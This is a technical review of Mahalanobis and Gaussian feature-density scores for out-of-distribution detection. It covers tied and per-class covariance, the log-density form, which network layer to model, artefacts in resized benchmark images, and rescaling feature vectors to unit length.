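# Covariance estimation, feature normalization and layer choice in Gaussian feature-density scores

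## What a Gaussian feature-density score computes

A Gaussian feature-density score measures how unusual an input to a trained neural network is compared with the network's training data. To build one, an engineer runs the training set through the trained network, records the activations at an internal layer, and fits Gaussian distributions to them. The system then runs each new input through the same network and flags it if its activations have low density under the fitted Gaussians. Fitting the Gaussians does not change the network or require examples of unusual inputs.

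A classifier with ten classes assigns one of them to any image, often with high confidence. If a detector flags the input, the system can instead call in a human, move to a safe state, or decline to predict (Müller and Hein, 2025, *Mahalanobis++*). For autonomous vehicles and robots, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, tie the need for detection to the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. That argument holds only within the operating conditions that the designers assumed, so a detector has to identify when the system leaves them.

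A score computed from a network's features cannot use information that the network has discarded. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin. The agent could ask an expert for its next action whenever its internal features received a high anomaly score from Deep SVDD, a detector that does not fit a Gaussian. This worked about as well as asking for help at random moments. Trinh and colleagues' explanation is that the features did not represent the coin. If so, a Gaussian fitted to the same features could not have detected that the coin had moved either.

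### Terms and measures

A feature vector $z$ is the list of $d$ activations that a chosen layer produces for one input. This is usually the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores (logits), though different layers capture different information. The class mean $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of the training inputs in class $c$. A covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is a $d \times d$ table whose diagonal entries are the variances of each feature and whose other entries measure how pairs of features vary together.

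In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different one. OOD inputs can differ in two ways. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but belong to known classes. Hodge and colleagues define this formally as a change in the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ while $p(y \mid x)$, the distribution of labels given an input, stays the same. Their examples include a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night, and a camera that starts to produce blurred pictures. Under semantic novelty, also called semantic shift, the input belongs to a class absent from training, such as a Chinese road sign in front of a car developed for the European market.

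Authors disagree about which of these a detector should catch. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as separate axes, each with its own detection task. *COOkeD* (2025) counts covariate-shifted images of known classes as in-distribution, on the grounds that a classifier should handle them. Under the *COOkeD* convention, a detector that rejects a blurred image of a known class, such as a dog, makes an error, even though that rejection could help someone detect a failing camera. *COOkeD* also explains two common benchmark labels: near-OOD sets differ from the training data only in their classes, while far-OOD sets also differ strongly in appearance and are easier to tell apart from it.

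Two metrics measure how well a score separates ID from OOD inputs. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a randomly drawn OOD input ranks as more unusual than a randomly drawn ID input, so chance is 50%. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) has a short proof of this equality. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that are also accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

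AUROC and FPR95 can give very different impressions of the same detector. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) set the pattern for this family of scores. It took a ResNet, a standard image network, trained on the ten classes of small photographs in CIFAR-10, and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The paper's basic score reached an AUROC of 93.92%, but at the threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it caught only 54.51% of the house numbers, which is an FPR95 of about 45%.

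### The tied-covariance score

Lee and colleagues' score takes three steps. The first computes the mean $\mu_c$ of each class from its $N_c$ training examples. The second computes one covariance matrix for all $C$ classes together, from the deviations of all $N$ training vectors from their own class means:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \sum_{i:\,y_i = c} (z_i - \mu_c)(z_i - \mu_c)^\top$$

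This is the tied covariance. Because each vector has its class mean subtracted first, $\Sigma$ describes the spread within classes and ignores how far apart the classes sit. The third step, for a new input, computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and keeps the smallest:

$$D_c(z) = (z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c), \qquad s(z) = \min_c D_c(z)$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from a mean, with the difference in each direction divided by the spread in that direction. A large $s(z)$ means the input is far from every known class. Practitioners usually set the threshold to accept 95% of held-out ID data, which again requires no OOD examples.

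The average squared distance from each training vector to its own class mean is exactly $d$, whatever the shape of the data, because it equals the trace of $\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma$. With 512 features, an ordinary training input therefore has a squared distance of around 512.

The score is still used with little change. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) achieves leading results on ImageNet, an image benchmark with 1,000 classes, by rescaling the features and adding one term to the same nearest-class distance. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) applies the tied score to recordings of brain activity. The score beat the detectors based on the network's predictions on three kinds of corruption, including shuffled channels.

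### Why Gaussians, and why one shared matrix

Lee and colleagues justify the model by way of the network's last step. A softmax classifier turns a feature vector into class probabilities by giving each class a weight vector $w_c$ and an offset $b_c$, exponentiating $w_c^\top z + b_c$, and dividing by the sum over classes. Suppose now that the features of each class really follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu_c$ and a common covariance $\Sigma$, and that class $c$ occurs with frequency $\pi_c$. Bayes' rule gives the probability of class $c$ as

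$$P(c \mid z) = \frac{\exp\left(\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} z - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c + \log \pi_c\right)}{\sum_{c'} \exp\left(\mu_{c'}^\top \Sigma^{-1} z - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_{c'}^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_{c'} + \log \pi_{c'}\right)}$$

The quadratic term $z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z$ cancels between numerator and denominator because it is the same for every class when the covariance is shared. This leaves a softmax classifier with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$ and the remaining terms as the offset. Gaussian classes with a shared covariance therefore imply a softmax posterior. Lee and colleagues suggest that the features of a trained softmax network "might also follow" such a distribution.

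Gaussian class densities with a shared covariance produce a softmax, but so do other densities. If the class densities have the form $h(z)\exp(\eta_c^\top z - A_c)$, where $\eta_c$ is a vector of parameters for class $c$, $A_c$ is a normalizing constant and $h$ is any function common to all classes, Bayes' rule gives a softmax because $h$ cancels. The shared Gaussian is the special case $h(z) = \exp(-\tfrac{1}{2} z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z)$. Independent Poisson counts with a different rate for each class also have this form. *Inference with Discriminative Posterior* (2008) quotes the general theorem that, with equally frequent classes, the log-odds between classes are linear in the features (up to a constant) exactly when the class densities belong to the same exponential family, a kind of family that includes the Gaussian and the Poisson. A network can also fit a softmax layer to features of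 any distribution, just as logistic regression fits the linear form directly, a point that *Exponential Family Discriminant Analysis* (2026) makes in passing.

This gap matters for OOD detection because a density score depends on $h$ to separate common feature vectors from rare ones when the odds between classes are the same. Training on class labels does not constrain $h$. Lee and colleagues support the Gaussian model with an experiment in which assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance matched the accuracy of the softmax layer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. But classification compares classes with each other, so $h$ cancels. The result is good evidence that the means and the shared matrix describe the boundaries between classes, but weak evidence about how density falls off far from all the classes.

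In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) call the assumption that all classes share a covariance implausible. A softmax layer compares inner products, which depend largely on angle, so the features of each class tend to stretch outward from the origin in that class's own direction, giving the classes different covariances. Müller and Hein tested the assumption on large ImageNet models and found that whether it holds depends on the model. It roughly held for one vision transformer, on which the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 31.3% against NINCO, a set of images from outside the ImageNet classes. It failed clearly for SwinV2-B, where the FPR95 was 58.2%, even though SwinV2-B is the better classifier (87.1% accuracy against 84.5%). The softmax argument therefore makes the Gaussian model a sensible first guess, but its fit has to be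 measured for each network.

### The log-density form

A squared distance and a Gaussian log-density are nearly the same number. For a single Gaussian with mean $\mu_y$ and covariance $\Sigma_y$,

$$\log q(z \mid y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[ D_y(z) + \log\det\Sigma_y + d\log 2\pi \right]$$

where $D_y$ now uses the covariance $\Sigma_y$. With one fixed covariance the last two terms are constants, and ranking inputs by distance or by density gives the same order. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) relies on this equivalence to find odd sentences with one Gaussian per layer of a language model. It keeps the Gaussian despite evidence that the features sometimes deviate from it, since no better-fitting alternative is apparent.

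With several classes, the natural density is a weighted sum. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (DDU), fit one Gaussian per class, each with its own covariance matrix, and score an input by

$$\log q(z) = \log \sum_{y} q(y)\, q(z \mid y)$$

where $q(y)$ is the share of training examples in class $y$. Low density marks the input as OOD, and the system should then not trust the prediction. High density means that the softmax output is worth reading, and its entropy (how evenly it spreads probability over the classes) tells a clear input from an ambiguous one.

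DDU deliberately leaves class prediction to the softmax layer. Mukhoti and colleagues show that a single mixture of Gaussians may be unable to maximize both the probability of labels given features, which is the best objective for classification, and the probability of the features themselves, which is the best objective for density estimation.

The sum over classes and the minimum distance rank inputs almost identically if the covariance is tied and the $C$ classes are equally frequent. In that case, $-2\log q(z)$ equals the smallest squared distance, plus a constant, plus a term between 0 and $2\log C$. That term is at most 4.6 for ten classes and 13.8 for a thousand, whereas squared distances are typically in the hundreds. The rankings can differ more when each class has its own covariance matrix (which may be singular). $\log\det\Sigma_y$ grows with the volume of a class's cloud, so at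 equal distance a tight class assigns a higher density than a loose one.

With an ordinarily trained network, the log-density distinguished CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 96.08%, compared with 94.44% for the entropy of the same network's softmax output. Mukhoti and colleagues raised the log-density's AUROC to 97.86% by also training the network with spectral normalization, which limits how strongly each layer can stretch its input. This is meant to prevent feature collapse, in which a network maps unfamiliar inputs onto the same features as familiar ones. Results were much weaker for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-O, a collection of difficult natural images from other classes. There, the log-density reached 59.44%, and softmax entropy was at chance.

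Adding up the densities directly fails in single precision because $\exp(-256)$ rounds to zero. Factoring out the largest exponent before summing avoids this. The sign is also easy to get wrong, because distance rises with unfamiliarity while log-density falls. DDU's pseudo-code stores the log-density under the name "epistemic uncertainty" and flags values above the threshold, which, taken literally, rejects the familiar inputs. The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) correctly give the score as the negative log-density, but the next sentence states that low log-density means low uncertainty, when it means high uncertainty. A flipped sign is at least easy to spot, since it turns an AUROC of 94% into 6%.

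### The distance, direction by direction

The matrix inverse in the formula hides which features drive the score. Every covariance matrix has $d$ perpendicular directions $u_1, \dots, u_d$, its eigenvectors, along which the data are uncorrelated, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance along $u_i$. In these coordinates, as Kamoi and Kobayashi write it, the squared distance is a plain sum:

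$$D(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}, \qquad y_i = u_i^\top (z - \mu)$$

Each term is a squared deviation divided by the variance in that direction, so a deviation of a given size contributes most in the directions where the training data vary least.

Take two features with mean zero and covariance $\mathrm{diag}(4,\ 0.25)$, which means standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The points $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ both lie at Euclidean distance 2 from the mean. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are

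$$\frac{2^2}{4} = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{2^2}{0.25} = 16$$

The first point is one standard deviation from the mean, which is unremarkable. The second is four standard deviations from the mean, where the Gaussian density is lower by a factor of $e^{7.5}$, about 1,800.

In a real network the imbalance is far greater. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that in a ResNet with 512 features, trained on CIFAR-10, nine directions held about 70% of the variance. The other 503 share the rest, but each contributes a full term to the sum. They attribute most of the score's success to those low-variance directions. *ReMaD* (2026) warns that a direction with almost no variance may hold only noise, which the division then magnifies. The division also magnifies estimation error. If a small sample put the variance of the second feature at 0.05 instead of 0.25, the squared distance of $(0, 2)$ would jump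 from 16 to 80 for the same input.

### The order of decisions

The remaining choices follow a fairly fixed order because each one changes the numbers used in the next. The first is the layer, which determines $d$ and what information the feature vectors contain. The second is whether to rescale the vectors to a common length. Rescaling has to happen before estimation because it changes every mean and covariance. The third is whether to estimate one covariance matrix for all classes or one for each class. Either way, the estimate must have a stable inverse, which usually requires some regularization. The EEG detector, for instance, adds 0.00001 to every diagonal entry.

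Even when the covariance matrix can be inverted safely, directions with low variance can have too much influence on the score. The builder therefore decides whether to keep them at full weight, drop them, or subtract a background distance that cancels part of their effect. If several layers each supply a score, the builder must also choose how to combine them. The last step is to run checks on held-out data before anyone relies on the threshold.

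## Choosing which layer to model

The distance formula works on the activations of any layer, and one pass through the network produces all of them. An engineer can therefore fit Gaussians at several depths with little extra computation, yet most published detectors use only the penultimate layer. The usual argument for using other layers is a rule of thumb that early layers detect covariate shift, such as noise or a new scanner, and late layers detect semantic novelty. This rule holds for only some shifts, and some of the best-known evidence for using early layers may come from faulty test images.

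### From feature maps to a feature vector

A convolutional layer outputs one feature map for each channel (a learned filter), recording how strongly that filter responds at each position in the image. In the usual version of ResNet-18 for 32 × 32 images, the second of four stages outputs 128 maps of 16 × 16 positions, or 32,768 numbers per image. A covariance matrix over all of these numbers would have about a billion entries, far too many to estimate reliably from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

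Lee and colleagues avoid this by averaging each map over its positions:

$$z_k = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} h_{k,i,j}$$

Here $h_{k,i,j}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$, and $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the map. The second stage of the ResNet then gives a vector of 128 features, and the last stage gives one of 512. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) point out in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* that another benefit of averaging is that the amount of computation after it does not grow with image resolution.

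A vision transformer splits an image into patches and represents each patch with a vector called a token. Krumpl and colleagues average the tokens of a layer. Many transformers also have a class token, an extra vector that gathers information from the patches for the final prediction. The class token is a natural feature vector at the last layer but a poor one near the input, because it starts out identical for every image and has had little opportunity to gather information.

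Averaging discards position, so rearranging the activations within a map does not change the pooled vector. It also dilutes the effect of anything small. If an artefact covers 5% of the positions in one map and raises the activations there by 2, the pooled value rises by only 0.1. If that value has a standard deviation of 0.05 across normal images, and no other channel responds, the artefact adds about 4 to the squared distance, and one twice as large would add about 16. The ordinary total for 128 Gaussian features is 128, with a standard deviation of 16, so the smaller artefact is hard to notice.

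Instead of averaging the features, *COMBOOD* (2026) uses their global extrema, and a maximum keeps the full value of a small bright patch. With these features, a Mahalanobis score was accurate on many far-OOD tasks but still unsatisfactory on near-OOD ones. *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations* (Postels, Blum and colleagues, 2020) applies principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the training data vary most. PCA can preserve some information about position but, as Postels and colleagues acknowledge, it ignores the translational structure of convolutional features. The same texture therefore gives a different vector when it moves across the image.

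### Why depth should matter

The first layers of an image network respond to edges, colours and fine texture within a few pixels. Noise or a change of contrast directly alters these responses, and so their averages. Lee and colleagues say they use low-level features because these carry more "input-specific information" than the final ones.

Later layers can only lose information about the image, because each layer is a fixed function of the one before it. Postels and colleagues write this as a chain of inequalities in the entropy $H$, which measures how much information a random quantity carries:

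$$H(x) \ge H(z_1) \ge H(z_2) \ge \dots \ge H(z_L)$$

Training for classification determines which information disappears. A dog should keep its label in dim light, so a network classifies better if its late features do not vary with brightness. To a first approximation, a change in appearance that moves the early features by $\delta$ moves the late features by $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the late features with respect to the early ones. For an input that started at a class mean, the squared distance at the late layer becomes

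$$\delta^\top J^\top \Sigma^{-1} J \delta$$

This is zero if training has driven $J\delta$ to zero. In practice, $J\delta$ is usually small but nonzero, and low-variance directions can amplify it, so late layers remain somewhat sensitive to appearance.

*Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) offers some independent support. It compared classifiers on intermediate layers with a retrained last layer, using a few labelled examples of shifted data. Across six datasets, the best intermediate layer generally gave higher accuracy on the shifted data, even after controlling for the number of features. The task was to classify shifted inputs rather than detect them, but the result indicates that the penultimate layer had lost useful information.

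The inequalities also apply to semantic novelty, so an early layer holds at least as much information about an unknown class as a late one. But a Gaussian score uses only means and covariances. In an early layer, the class means are close together compared with the spread around them, so the distances to all the classes are nearly equal and the score mostly measures how far an image is from the average image. An unfamiliar animal with ordinary fur on ordinary grass therefore gets a score typical of known classes. Classification training separates the classes in the late layers, which leaves gaps where a member of an unknown class can land, unless feature collapse maps it onto a known class.

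Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested this division of labour by removing the second-stage features from a detector that applied a Mahalanobis score to features from the second and fourth stages of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. AUROC fell from 91.6% to 89.9% on house numbers and from 99.8% to 98.6% on synthetic noise, but it stayed at about 90% on unfamiliar CIFAR-100 classes. These results fit the rule, but the evidence is weak because the ablation used a single random seed, and the full detector's average AUROC varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.85 points. Another limitation is that Ray passed the distance through a small network trained on house numbers and noise before computing the final score.

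### Early layers and badly resized images

The best-known case for early layers comes from Lee and colleagues, who measured the AUROC of the tied-covariance score at each block of a DenseNet, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. The test inputs came from SVHN, LSUN (scene photographs), TinyImageNet (a 200-class subset of ImageNet) and DeepFool, an attack that alters images slightly so that the classifier mislabels them. Early blocks often did better than the final features on LSUN, TinyImageNet and DeepFool. A ResNet showed similar trends.

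The rule predicts the DeepFool result, because the attack changes pixels but not the true class. The LSUN and TinyImageNet results are harder to explain. Both datasets consist of ordinary photographs, mostly of things that are not CIFAR-10 classes, so late layers should have performed better.

The way researchers prepared these two sets may explain the puzzle. The original images are much larger than CIFAR's 32 × 32 pixels, so *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) made two small versions of each set, one by cropping random patches and one by shrinking whole images. Many later studies reused the files. *CSI* (2020) found that a broken resizing operation had left artificial noise in the shrunken images. A simple statistic of the image data detected these images surprisingly well, even though it does not capture what they depict. It no longer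 detected them after *CSI* rebuilt the sets with a correct resizing operation.

*Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019) showed that a detector can do well on some benchmarks without a neural network. It fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to the pixel values of CIFAR-10. Average precision, a measure of how well a score ranks unusual inputs first, was 99.03% on shrunken TinyImageNet and 99.77% on shrunken LSUN. It dropped to 11.17% when the task was to recognize a CIFAR-10 class left out of training. Guessing would give about 10% if one test image in ten belonged to the missing class.

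*Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) isolated the effect by shrinking the original LSUN images with several interpolation methods. Nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies single pixels and skips the rest, came closest to reproducing the shared LSUN files, and existing detectors had unusually low false-positive rates on the images it produced. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) found a different fault in the cropped versions, a black frame two pixels wide around every image. Removing the frame changed the results of some detectors, including the Mahalanobis detector.

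If Lee and colleagues' LSUN and TinyImageNet images came from the shared files, the early blocks were probably detecting resizing noise. Their result would then support the first half of the rule, since resizing noise is a covariate shift, but would provide little evidence about whether early layers help with new classes. Repeating the block-by-block comparison on the corrected images would show whether the early blocks still help without that noise.

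### Shallow and deep layers on the same inputs

In a broader comparison, Postels and colleagues fitted a mixture of five Gaussians per class to the PCA-reduced activations at each of several layers and scored inputs by negative log-density. This model is more flexible than one Gaussian per class with a tied covariance, but it belongs to the same family.

In one experiment, Postels and colleagues rotated handwritten digits in steps of 20° and added increasing pixel noise to images of house numbers. Shallow layers flagged the altered images after smaller changes, which the researchers call more conservative. Deep layers responded only after larger changes, much like a deep ensemble, a set of separately trained networks whose disagreement measures uncertainty. A shallow layer suits someone who wants to detect noise before it causes errors, but it raises too many alarms for someone who wants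 a warning only when predictions are likely to be wrong.

The second experiment compared the layers of a ResNet-18 on different kinds of OOD input. The table gives some of the AUROC values in percent, averaged over five training runs. Layer 34 has ten dimensions, one per class, so it is the logit layer.

| Training data | Test inputs | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Layer 19 | Layer 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
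| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 99.1 | 97.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 |
| SVHN | White noise | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 90.3 |
| SVHN | SVHN rotated by 90° | 61.5 | 64.6 | 68.9 | 91.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 79.0 | 87.1 | 82.1 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | White noise | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 68.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 rotated by 90° | 55.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 75.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 4.2 | 2.9 | 9.1 | 73.6 |

As the rule predicts, the logit layer of the CIFAR-10 network did much worse than the layers before it on both white noise and STL-10. STL-10 is a set of photographs that shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10 and so differs from it mainly in appearance.

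Rotation is an exception to the rule. It is a covariate shift, since a photograph of a dog turned on its side still shows a dog, but the early layers barely detected it. Postels and colleagues attribute this to the low-level features of shallow convolutional layers, which are unlikely to represent a change to the image as a whole. Results from their fully connected network support this explanation. Every unit in its first layer receives the entire image, and that layer detected rotated digits with an AUROC of 97.8%.

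The last row shows the most serious failure. An AUROC of 4.2% means that layer 1 almost always ranked house numbers as more ordinary than CIFAR-10's own test images. A likely reason is that house-number images are smoother than photographs of animals and vehicles, so their early activations lie close to the centre of the training distribution, and a density score flags only inputs far from that centre. A flipped sign cannot be the cause, because the same layer separated white noise perfectly. Postels and colleagues connect the failure to a known problem with density models fitted directly to images. When the network was trained on house numbers instead, layer 1 detected CIFAR-10 at 99.1%. An early layer is therefore risky when the training images are varied and the unfamiliar ones may be plain. Blur could cause the same problem, since it removes texture.

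### Chest X-rays, module by module

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, compared layers in finer steps than the other studies covered here. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, they computed a Mahalanobis score after every operation in a ResNet-18, including each convolution, normalization and ReLU (which sets negative activations to zero). They averaged each feature map and gave each class its own covariance matrix.

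The first experiments used a network trained to distinguish an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung, and tested the score on held-out X-rays with artificial objects pasted at random positions. Grey squares covered 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the image, and larger squares were easier to detect, as one would expect after average pooling. The score detected the squares better at earlier layers and did poorly at the last hidden (penultimate) layer. For white rings, AUROC peaked at a different layer than for squares. Both shapes are foreign objects on an otherwise normal X-ray, so even a narrow category of covariate shift has no single best layer.

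Anthony and Kamnitsas then tested real differences between X-rays. They labelled half of the frontal X-rays by hand to find those with pacemakers. They trained a network to detect fluid around the lungs using only X-rays of patients without any support device, and used the X-rays with pacemakers as the OOD inputs. In another test, they trained on X-rays of men and used X-rays of women as the OOD inputs. The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over five splits of the data.

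| Where the score reads | ResNet-18, pacemakers | ResNet-18, unseen sex | VGG16, pacemakers | VGG16, unseen sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 57.1 | 55.6 | 55.8 | 55.2 |
| Best single point | 75.1 | 72.2 | 76.4 | 76.3 |

At the last hidden layer, the Mahalanobis score did slightly worse than the network's own softmax confidence, which reached 58.4% for pacemakers on the ResNet. Using features from the best point in the network added 17 to 21 percentage points. Anthony and Kamnitsas found that point by looking at the OOD results, so these gains are an upper limit on what a builder should expect.

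Anthony and Kamnitsas divided the ResNet into four parts from shallow to deep and found that pacemakers were easiest to detect in the fourth part and patient sex in the third. In VGG16, an older convolutional network, the fourth part was best for both. Pacemakers and patient sex count as covariate shifts here because they leave the diagnostic classes unchanged, so a builder following the rule would have chosen the early layers instead.

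Together with the rotation results, this suggests that the size and complexity of the changed pattern predict the best depth better than whether the label changes. Noise is visible within a few pixels, while a pacemaker has a shape, and the difference between male and female chests involves anatomy across much of the image.

Since different patterns peaked at different depths, Anthony and Kamnitsas built a separate detector for each of the four parts. Within part $b$, which contains the set of measuring points $L_b$, they standardized each score $s_\ell$ using its mean $m_\ell$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\ell$ on the training data, and added the results:

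$$S_b(x) = \sum_{\ell \in L_b} \frac{s_\ell(x) - m_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

Standardizing prevents a layer with large distances from dominating the sum. Scores taken after a ReLU were generally better than those taken after the preceding convolution or normalization, which motivated a version that used only the ReLU outputs. On pacemakers, the four ResNet detectors in that version reached AUROCs of 63.6%, 68.8%, 71.7% and 76.2% from shallow to deep. The deepest detector slightly outperformed the best single point.

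Each of the four detectors has its own threshold, and the system flags an X-ray if any detector does. On pacemakers and unseen sex together, the system reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on ID and OOD inputs) of 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for a single sum over layers with optimized weights. The comparison favours the four detectors because Anthony and Kamnitsas searched for thresholds that suited these two tasks, and they describe the result as an upper bound. Combining detectors can also increase false alarms. If each of the four accepts 95% of normal inputs, the combined system may accept as few as 80%, so each threshold has to be looser than for a single detector.

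### Scores that reuse the final layer's head

Two recent studies use non-Gaussian scores to study depth in large pretrained models. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) tested seven families of vision models, with ImageNet as the known data. Some were classifiers. Others, such as CLIP, place images and written descriptions in a shared space. This permits zero-shot detection, in which the detector compares an image with a description of each known class and needs no training images. The OOD score is the highest resulting class probability, and a low value marks an input as unfamiliar.

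Most of the models did best at the final layer. Using a single intermediate layer gave marginal and inconsistent gains, such as a lower FPR95 at the third layer of DINOv2, a model trained without labels. Averaging the scores of several layers helped more, especially for CLIP.

This is weaker evidence against early layers than it may appear. Meza De la Jara and colleagues scored intermediate layers by passing their features through the head meant for the model's final features, which converts them into class scores or into the space shared with text. That head was not trained on intermediate features, and in supervised models the early layers produced almost uniform class probabilities. Some networks also needed a random projection to match dimensions. A Gaussian score avoids these problems because it estimates new means and a new covariance matrix at every layer.

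The test data also complicate the comparison. One of the OOD sets is made up of scene photographs from Places, and *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* uses ImageNet paired with Places as an example where both the classes and the appearance of the images change. We therefore can't tell from a good result at the final layer which change the score detected.

In medical images, the same kind of score pointed to other layers. Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026), in *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*, tested UniMedCLIP, a CLIP-style model for medical images. Early layers worked best for histology images, which show stained cells under a microscope, and middle layers worked best for brain MRI. Rai and colleagues think this is because shifts in histology appear mainly in texture, while shifts in brain scans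 involve anatomical structure.

The histology result agrees with evidence from Gaussian scores. Krumpl and colleagues fitted weights to the Mahalanobis scores of a ResNet's four blocks, and the weights were higher for shallow blocks on some histology shifts, middle blocks on endoscopy and deep blocks on ImageNet. A Mahalanobis score on the penultimate layer alone averaged 78.1% AUROC on the histology benchmark, compared with 89.8% on ImageNet.

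It is less clear which kind of shift the early layers detect in histology. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), which assembled both medical benchmarks, describes near-OOD histology sets that contain other cancer types and sometimes tissue from dogs. Most of these sets also differ in scanner or staining. Even with a selected combination of layers, Rai and colleagues reached only 54.6% on the near-OOD sets with UniMedCLIP, against 97.4% on the far-OOD sets, which contain cell images from other medical applications.

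For brain MRI, the final layer's weakness seems to come from the score rather than from missing information. Rai and colleagues' final-layer score had an AUROC of 8.6% on the far-OOD scans of hearts and abdomens, which matched the brain descriptions better than real brain scans did. Krumpl and colleagues applied a Mahalanobis score to the penultimate layer of a network trained on brain scans from the same collection, and it averaged 98.7%. The two studies used different networks and mixes of OOD sets, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but the second result shows that a late layer can work well for brain MRI.

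The clearest support for late layers comes from SSB-Hard, a test set of classes that are absent from ImageNet's 1,000 but close to them. A relative Mahalanobis distance on the penultimate layer reached an AUROC of 75.5% on this set, while Krumpl and colleagues' own method, PRISM, which adds shallower layers, reached 68.8%. PRISM scored higher on average across their benchmarks, so the extra layers seem to have hurt detection on this kind of input in particular. The two methods also differ in other ways, so depth may not explain the whole gap.

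### Matching the layer to the expected shift

The rule of using early layers for covariate shift and late layers for semantic novelty is reliable only at the extremes. Early layers are suited to detecting pixel noise, and late layers to detecting closely related new classes. For changes in between, it helps to ask how much of the image one would need to see to notice the change.

| Expected shift | Where to start | Evidence |
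|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise, faulty resizing | Early layers | Postels and colleagues; *CSI* |
| Small patches at random positions | Early to middle layers | Anthony and Kamnitsas |
| Staining or tissue texture | Early layers | Rai and colleagues; Krumpl and colleagues |
| Rotated or upside-down images | Late layers | Postels and colleagues |
| Implants, or patients with different anatomy | Late layers, but before the last hidden one | Anthony and Kamnitsas |
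| New classes that resemble known ones | Penultimate layer | Krumpl and colleagues |

The entries for noise, patches, rotation and anatomy come from experiments that compared Gaussian scores layer by layer. The evidence for the other entries is less direct. The link from *CSI* to early layers is inferred from how easily image statistics reveal the noise, the single-layer results for histology come from a concept-matching score, and the entry for new classes depends on a comparison between two methods.

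To use the table, a builder first has to specify how the inputs might change. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) lists seven sources of shift in clinics: the type of scan, the body part, the viewing angle, image quality, acquisition and preprocessing, the disease or structure in view, and the group of patients. A builder can imitate several of these on held-out ID images by adding noise, rotating the images, changing their contrast or pasting in an object, and then compute the AUROC at each layer. Classes held out of training can stand in for new ones, although this requires training another network without them. For convolutional networks, the ReLU outputs are the sensible places to measure.

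Such a test should include several versions of each change. A layer chosen using only grey squares may work poorly for rings. An AUROC well below 50% at an early layer is a sign that plain images are scoring as typical.

Sometimes the type of shift is not known in advance, or the system has to detect both noise and new classes. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) derives a separate score for each type of shift. The more common approach is to use several layers. *TrustMix* (2026) found that, in its deeper architectures, averaging the Mahalanobis distance over several blocks gave a better OOD signal than using the last layer alone.

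## Rescaling feature vectors to a common length

After choosing a layer, a builder can fit Gaussians to the feature vectors as they are or first divide each vector by its length. The length, or L2 norm, of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared activations, written $\|z\|$. L2 normalization replaces $z$ with

$$\hat{z} = \frac{z}{\|z\|}$$

Normalization scales every feature vector to length one, keeping only its direction. The method computes the class means and the tied covariance from the normalized vectors, and normalizes each new input's feature vector before measuring its distance. This takes about one extra line of code. In tests by Müller and Hein, normalization improved detection on 41 of 44 ImageNet models and worsened it on the other three. It also discards the vector's original length, which some detectors use.
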